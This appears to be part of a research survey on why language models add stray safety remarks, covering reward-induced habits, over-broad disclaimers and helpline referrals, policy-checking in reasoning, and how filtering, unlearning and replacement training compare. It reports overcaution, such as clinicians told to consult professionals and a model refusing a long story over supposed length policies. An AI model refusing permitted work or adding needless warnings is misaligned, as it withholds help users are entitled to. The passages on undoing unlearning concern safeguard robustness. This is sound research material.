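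OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to the prompt. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when a creature is clearly relevant.

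The instruction not to mention goblins could not have caused the model's habit of mentioning them, because the habit began months earlier. OpenAI describes no earlier training against goblins, and does not report whether the instruction made the mentions rarer or more common.

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company did not retrain a model without the reward to check whether the mentions of goblins would disappear. But their concentration in one personality, the bias in the reward and the creatures in the training data all suggest that the reward caused them. The case shows that a model can learn to mention something in one setting and then do so where it makes no sense, and that the habit can pass to a later model. Warnings could spread in the same way if a reward happened to favour answers with safety caveats.

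### Unsolicited warnings

Researchers have counted warnings and referrals mainly in answers about health, where they are at least loosely relevant. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models gave 35,055 answers to questions about mental health, and 85% advised seeing a professional. The share was 95% when a patient or caregiver asked, and still 66% when a clinician presented the same case.

Telling a clinician to consult a professional is probably the closest thing to a misplaced warning that anyone has measured on this scale. The advice can be appropriate, because a clinician may need a specialist's opinion. All 41 models adjusted to the person asking, giving this advice less often to clinicians.

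The same study counted disclaimers in which the model said it was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. They appeared in 11% of answers overall, but 21 of the models added one to fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus added one to 91%. If disclaimers were a general side effect of training models to avoid giving medical advice, we might expect them to be spread more evenly across models. A difference this large looks more like the result of particular choices in one developer's training.

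Disclaimers have also become rarer over time. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. For questions about medical images, the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Developers kept training their models to refuse harmful requests throughout, so refusal training does not inevitably add warnings to answers. But the models also changed in many other ways, and a decline in medical disclaimers is weak evidence about stray remarks on weapons.

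Referrals to crisis helplines have a simpler explanation. OpenAI states in *Helping people when they need it most* that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 hotline in the United States. If ChatGPT sometimes gives such a referral where it does not belong, it would be applying a taught response too widely, as with the stock refusals discussed earlier.

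A helpline referral might not come from the model. According to OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT*, a small message such as "Help is available" can appear when the company's systems detect certain content. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user of OpenAI's forum complains that hotline numbers kept interrupting clearly autobiographical conversations. The complaint is plausible, but it is a single report, and it is unclear whether the model wrote those messages or a separate system inserted them.

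### Models that check the rules

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes consider whether a request is allowed. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was asked how to delete its own files, it reasoned that it had to check for disallowed content, decided that the request was allowed, and answered. A forum post, *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, describes a larger model in the same family refusing to write a very long story because of supposed OpenAI policies about length. Both are anecdotes, and no published study appears to have measured how often models check content policies during innocent tasks.

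A model could pick up the habit from its training data, and some researchers have published the prompts they use to write that data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) gives a model a request and a set of safety policies, and asks it to cite the relevant passages as it reasons. The prompt includes instructions to think of the policies as its memory, presumably so that a model trained on the output will recall them without being given them. It also includes an instruction not to mention irrelevant sections, which should limit stray mentions.

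The prompts in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) instruct the model that edits the training data to insert, at random, a remark that a request seems normal but that the assistant should consult the safety policy anyway, "for maximum rigor". In the sample reasoning, the assistant judges a question legitimate, then looks for policies about locks and lock picking. A model trained on such examples may well bring up lock picking when someone asks about a front door, but its developers would have taught it to do so directly.

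Not every check mentions a specific topic, though. The one by gpt-oss-20b referred only to disallowed content in general. A model could also mention weapons in its reasoning every time it is asked for a recipe, and users who see only the final answer would not notice.

### How to tell the causes apart

No published study appears to link spurious mentions to avoidance training. The goblins came from a reward, the measured warnings appeared in answers about health, and the evidence on policy checks consists of anecdotes and training prompts. That doesn't rule out the link, because nobody seems to have run the right test. Anyone who finds a remark about weapons in a stew recipe should consider at least these causes:

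| Cause | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| A reward | The scoring system prefers answers that contain the remark to similar answers without it, and the remark becomes more common during reinforcement learning |
| Training data | The remark, or something very like it, appears in the fine-tuning examples, and a model trained without those examples doesn't make it |
| Naming in the prompt | The remark disappears when the operator's instructions are removed, with the weights unchanged |
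| A learned habit of checking rules | The topic appears in the model's reasoning before it appears in the answer, and cutting the check from the reasoning removes the remark |
| Greater accessibility after avoidance training | The remark is more common than in a model with equal exposure to the topic but no training to refuse it, and deleting the topic's direction stops it |

Naming the forbidden topic in the prompt is the easiest cause to test, because the test requires no access to the training. It is also a realistic cause. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 4,725 emphatic rules in system prompts, the instructions that operators place ahead of a user's message. Only 56 concerned harmful content, so most operators seem more worried about tools and formatting. But in the prompts that Anthropic has published for five Claude models, safety policy accounts for an average of 34.5%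 of the words the study classified. A request for a recipe may therefore reach such a model along with a good deal of text about dangerous topics.

The causes can also combine. OpenAI's goblins began with a reward, spread through training data and ended up in a prompt. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5 would have found creatures in its fine-tuning data and might have missed the reward that had put them into earlier models' answers. Finding one cause doesn't rule out another, so researchers would have to remove each in turn to see how much of the habit remains.

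They would also need many recipes. If a model writes *n* recipes without a stray remark, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than one recipe in 10,000 contains a remark about weapons would therefore take about 30,000 recipes without one. Comparing two models that both make such remarks very rarely would take more.

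## Would removing or replacing the topic work better than penalising it?

Avoidance training usually starts with a model that already knows a topic and teaches it to avoid that topic. A developer could instead leave the topic out of the training data, try to erase it afterwards, or teach the model what to say in its place. These methods can affect what the model knows, whether it recognises the topic, and how often it mentions it. The suspicion about the stew recipe is about how often the model mentions the topic, and a method that removes knowledge well may not change that.

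### Leaving the topic out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
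2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more blocked terms, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents more than once, so that every model's total was 550 billion tokens.

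Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they showed no apparent loss on subjects outside biology. They were then trained on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

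The filtered models still did well on questions about a paper when the prompt included a summary that contained the answer, so they could understand and use text on a subject they had barely seen in training. The blocklist also let through any document with only one blocked term, so the models presumably still saw the word "pathogen" quite often. Filtering removed the details of the topic but left its vocabulary. A model needs only the vocabulary to make a stray remark about pathogens in a recipe, so there is little reason to expect this kind of filtering to prevent such remarks, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test for them.

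### A skill that survives the filter

Removal had much less effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the released model and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

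Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, along with the source code and a short hint, and counted how often it could make the software run code of its choosing. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released model on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model therefore kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points that the version without the removal gained over Kimi K3.

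Part of the explanation may be that the filter came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so anything K3 had already learned about security was still there. The other part is probably that someone who understands a program very well can often figure out how to break it, whereas general knowledge of biology doesn't reveal the result of an experiment one has never read about. If a model can reconstruct a topic from related ones, a developer would have to remove those too, which for hacking means a good deal of programming.

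These are the company's figures on its own test. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights have since become public, so outsiders can check the 81%, but they would need the unreleased version to check the 90.5%. The test also measures only what the model can do, and a model could be very good at hacking without ever bringing it up.

### Erasing it afterwards

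Filtering can't help a developer whose model has already finished its main training. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from such a model. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of the strongest, called circuit breaking, which trains the model on harmless text and on text about the unwanted topic at the same time. The training keeps the activations on harmless text as they were, and pushes those on the unwanted topic until they are perpendicular to the original ones. The aim is to leave nothing about the topic for later layers to use. Circuit breaking therefore targets the model's representation of the topic, whereas ordinary refusal training seems to leave harm about as easy to read from the activations as it was before.

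At first, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, slightly better in the multiple-choice format and slightly worse in the harder one. Circuit-broken models also struggled with the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, an effect filtering could not produce.

Then the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, which means that most of the knowledge had still been in the model. The filtered models learned nothing about the topic from the same articles. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that at most a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but it failed against an attacker who both retrained the model and put the answer in the prompt.

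Circuit breaking made the knowledge harder to reach for a while, but the topic returned once the pressure was off. Nothing in these results suggests that the knowledge came back stronger than it was before unlearning, when the model could answer the questions without any retraining.

### Teaching the model what to say instead

There is a mathematical reason to prefer replacing a forbidden word to only penalising it. Fine-tuning a model to write a different word lowers the forbidden word's logit in proportion to its probability *p*, so the effect weakens as the word becomes less likely. Penalising the word directly lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the effect strengthens instead.

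| Probability of the forbidden word | Downward push from training on a replacement | Downward push from a bare penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Training the model on a replacement pushes the unwanted word down less as the word becomes rare, whereas a bare penalty pushes harder, which adds to the squeezing effect. A replacement also specifies where the lost probability should go, much as the red Volkswagen gave the students in Wegner's experiment something else to think about. DPO combines a replacement with a penalty, and its push weakens once the gap between the preferred and rejected answers is wide.

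The best-known attempt to train models this way is *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024). They wanted a chatbot that could avoid any subject its operator named, such as an adviser on British universities that must not bring up American ones. They collected about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, and had a language model write conversations in which the chatbot mentions the forbidden one. The same model then criticised the chatbot's last answer and rewrote it to lead back to the permitted subject. Finally, they used DPO to train the chatbot to prefer the rewritten answer to the original.

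| Share of answers that mention the topic | No instruction | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-weight model, before training | 33% | 36% |
| 7-billion-weight model, after training | 34% | 17% |
| 13-billion-weight model, before training | 34% | 34% |
| 13-billion-weight model, after training | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction was useless or slightly harmful. Afterwards it roughly halved the mentions. The test used pairs that were absent from the training data, so the models had learned to obey a ban in the prompt rather than to avoid particular topics. Training on a very large number of examples of steering away from a named subject also did not make the models more likely to raise such subjects when nobody had banned them, as the "no instruction" column shows. Also measuring mentions of the subjects used in training would have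 better tested the suspicion that avoidance training makes a topic more accessible.

The study can't show that replacing beats penalising, because it had no model trained on only the rewritten answers or only the penalty. The content of the replacement also matters. The paper's example of graceful redirection is an answer in which the chatbot apologises for not being an expert in photography and offers tips on still-life painting. If photography was the forbidden topic, as it seems to have been, training on answers like this would reward the model for naming it, as stock refusals do.

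O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing the facts. They used a language model to introduce errors into the biology documents, either subtly or by working in constant references to school-level cell biology, and added the results to the last phase of training. They expected this to work better than filtering alone, but further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of real knowledge. The false documents cannot have taught the models the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological language made the models more attuned to the subject and helped them guess. This is a small example of how hard it is to remove a topic by training on text about it.

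### Showing the model more of it

A stranger option is to give the model more of the unwanted material and rely on later training or steering to keep it out of the output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried this with toxic language. Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the directions for those concepts must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other,

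*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and, say, slang have nearly the same direction, *E* is close to 1 and suppressing toxicity will damage slang as well. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and it became less so as its share of the data grew.

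The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-weight model, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. With more 4chan text, the models became steadily better at detecting toxicity. The researchers also fitted probes to each attention head. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean model, but a few heads became particularly good at detecting toxicity.

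The models trained on 4chan data were more toxic than the others at first, but less toxic once the researchers tried to reduce toxicity. The researchers used an instruction in the prompt, two kinds of further training, and steering, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

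| Toxicity of the output | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The DPO row is the closest to avoidance training. DPO took 2.5 points off the clean model's score and 22 off the other's. The suspicion about the stew recipe assumes that a model mentions a concept more when its internal version of that concept is stronger. But the model with the clearer concept of toxicity produced less toxic text, at least after training, because a direction that is more distinct from its neighbours is easier to suppress. So even if avoidance training sharpened a model's concept of weapons, weapons would not necessarily appear in more recipes.

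This evidence has some weaknesses. The probes compared the clean model with one whose training data was 25% toxic, but the best steering results came from the model with 10%. The experiments didn't vary entanglement separately from the data, so some other effect of training on 4chan could have made the difference. Strong steering also made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and harmed it more than the clean model. In a further test using 200 prompts designed to break the safeguards, attacks on the strongly steered models succeeded 38.5% of the time when the training data included toxic text and 46% when it didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

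We also can't tell from the table whether penalties work better than replacements. Supervised fine-tuning, which only shows the model good answers, had much less effect than DPO, but the two used different data, and neither dataset was designed specifically to reduce toxicity. We still lack the comparison that would settle this, which would use the same prompts and good answers with and without a penalised alternative.

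### The danger a model was never shown

*Deep Ignorance* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* seem to give opposite advice about what to filter. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the right approach depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Knowledge, such as a laboratory procedure, is precise and comes from relatively few documents, so removing those documents works. A tendency, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge. A model can pick it up from almost anywhere, and may have to understand the behaviour to avoid it. They present this as speculation, but it fits the results so far. Under this distinction, making stray remarks about weapons is also a tendency, since it takes no expertise.

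The main drawback of removal is that a model may fail to recognise what it was never shown. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and others in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it, and their own results agree. The question is more open for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had no training in following instructions or refusing requests, and the experiments tested their knowledge, not their ability to recognise a dangerous request. The models could clearly make sense of a technical passage when given one, so a similar model with web search might explain a hazardous paper competently without having learned why it should be cautious. A separate classifier could catch some of these cases, but part of the system would then still need knowledge of the topic.

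If a developer's model keeps adding remarks about weapons to recipes, removing all its knowledge of weapons would be excessive. It would make more sense to remove the remarks from the training examples, as OpenAI did with its creature words, and train on the clean recipes. The developer could also add DPO pairs that differ only in the remark, but this carries a risk, because pairs of very similar answers caused likelihood displacement in the work of Razin and colleagues. Plain fine-tuning on the clean recipes would be safer to try first.
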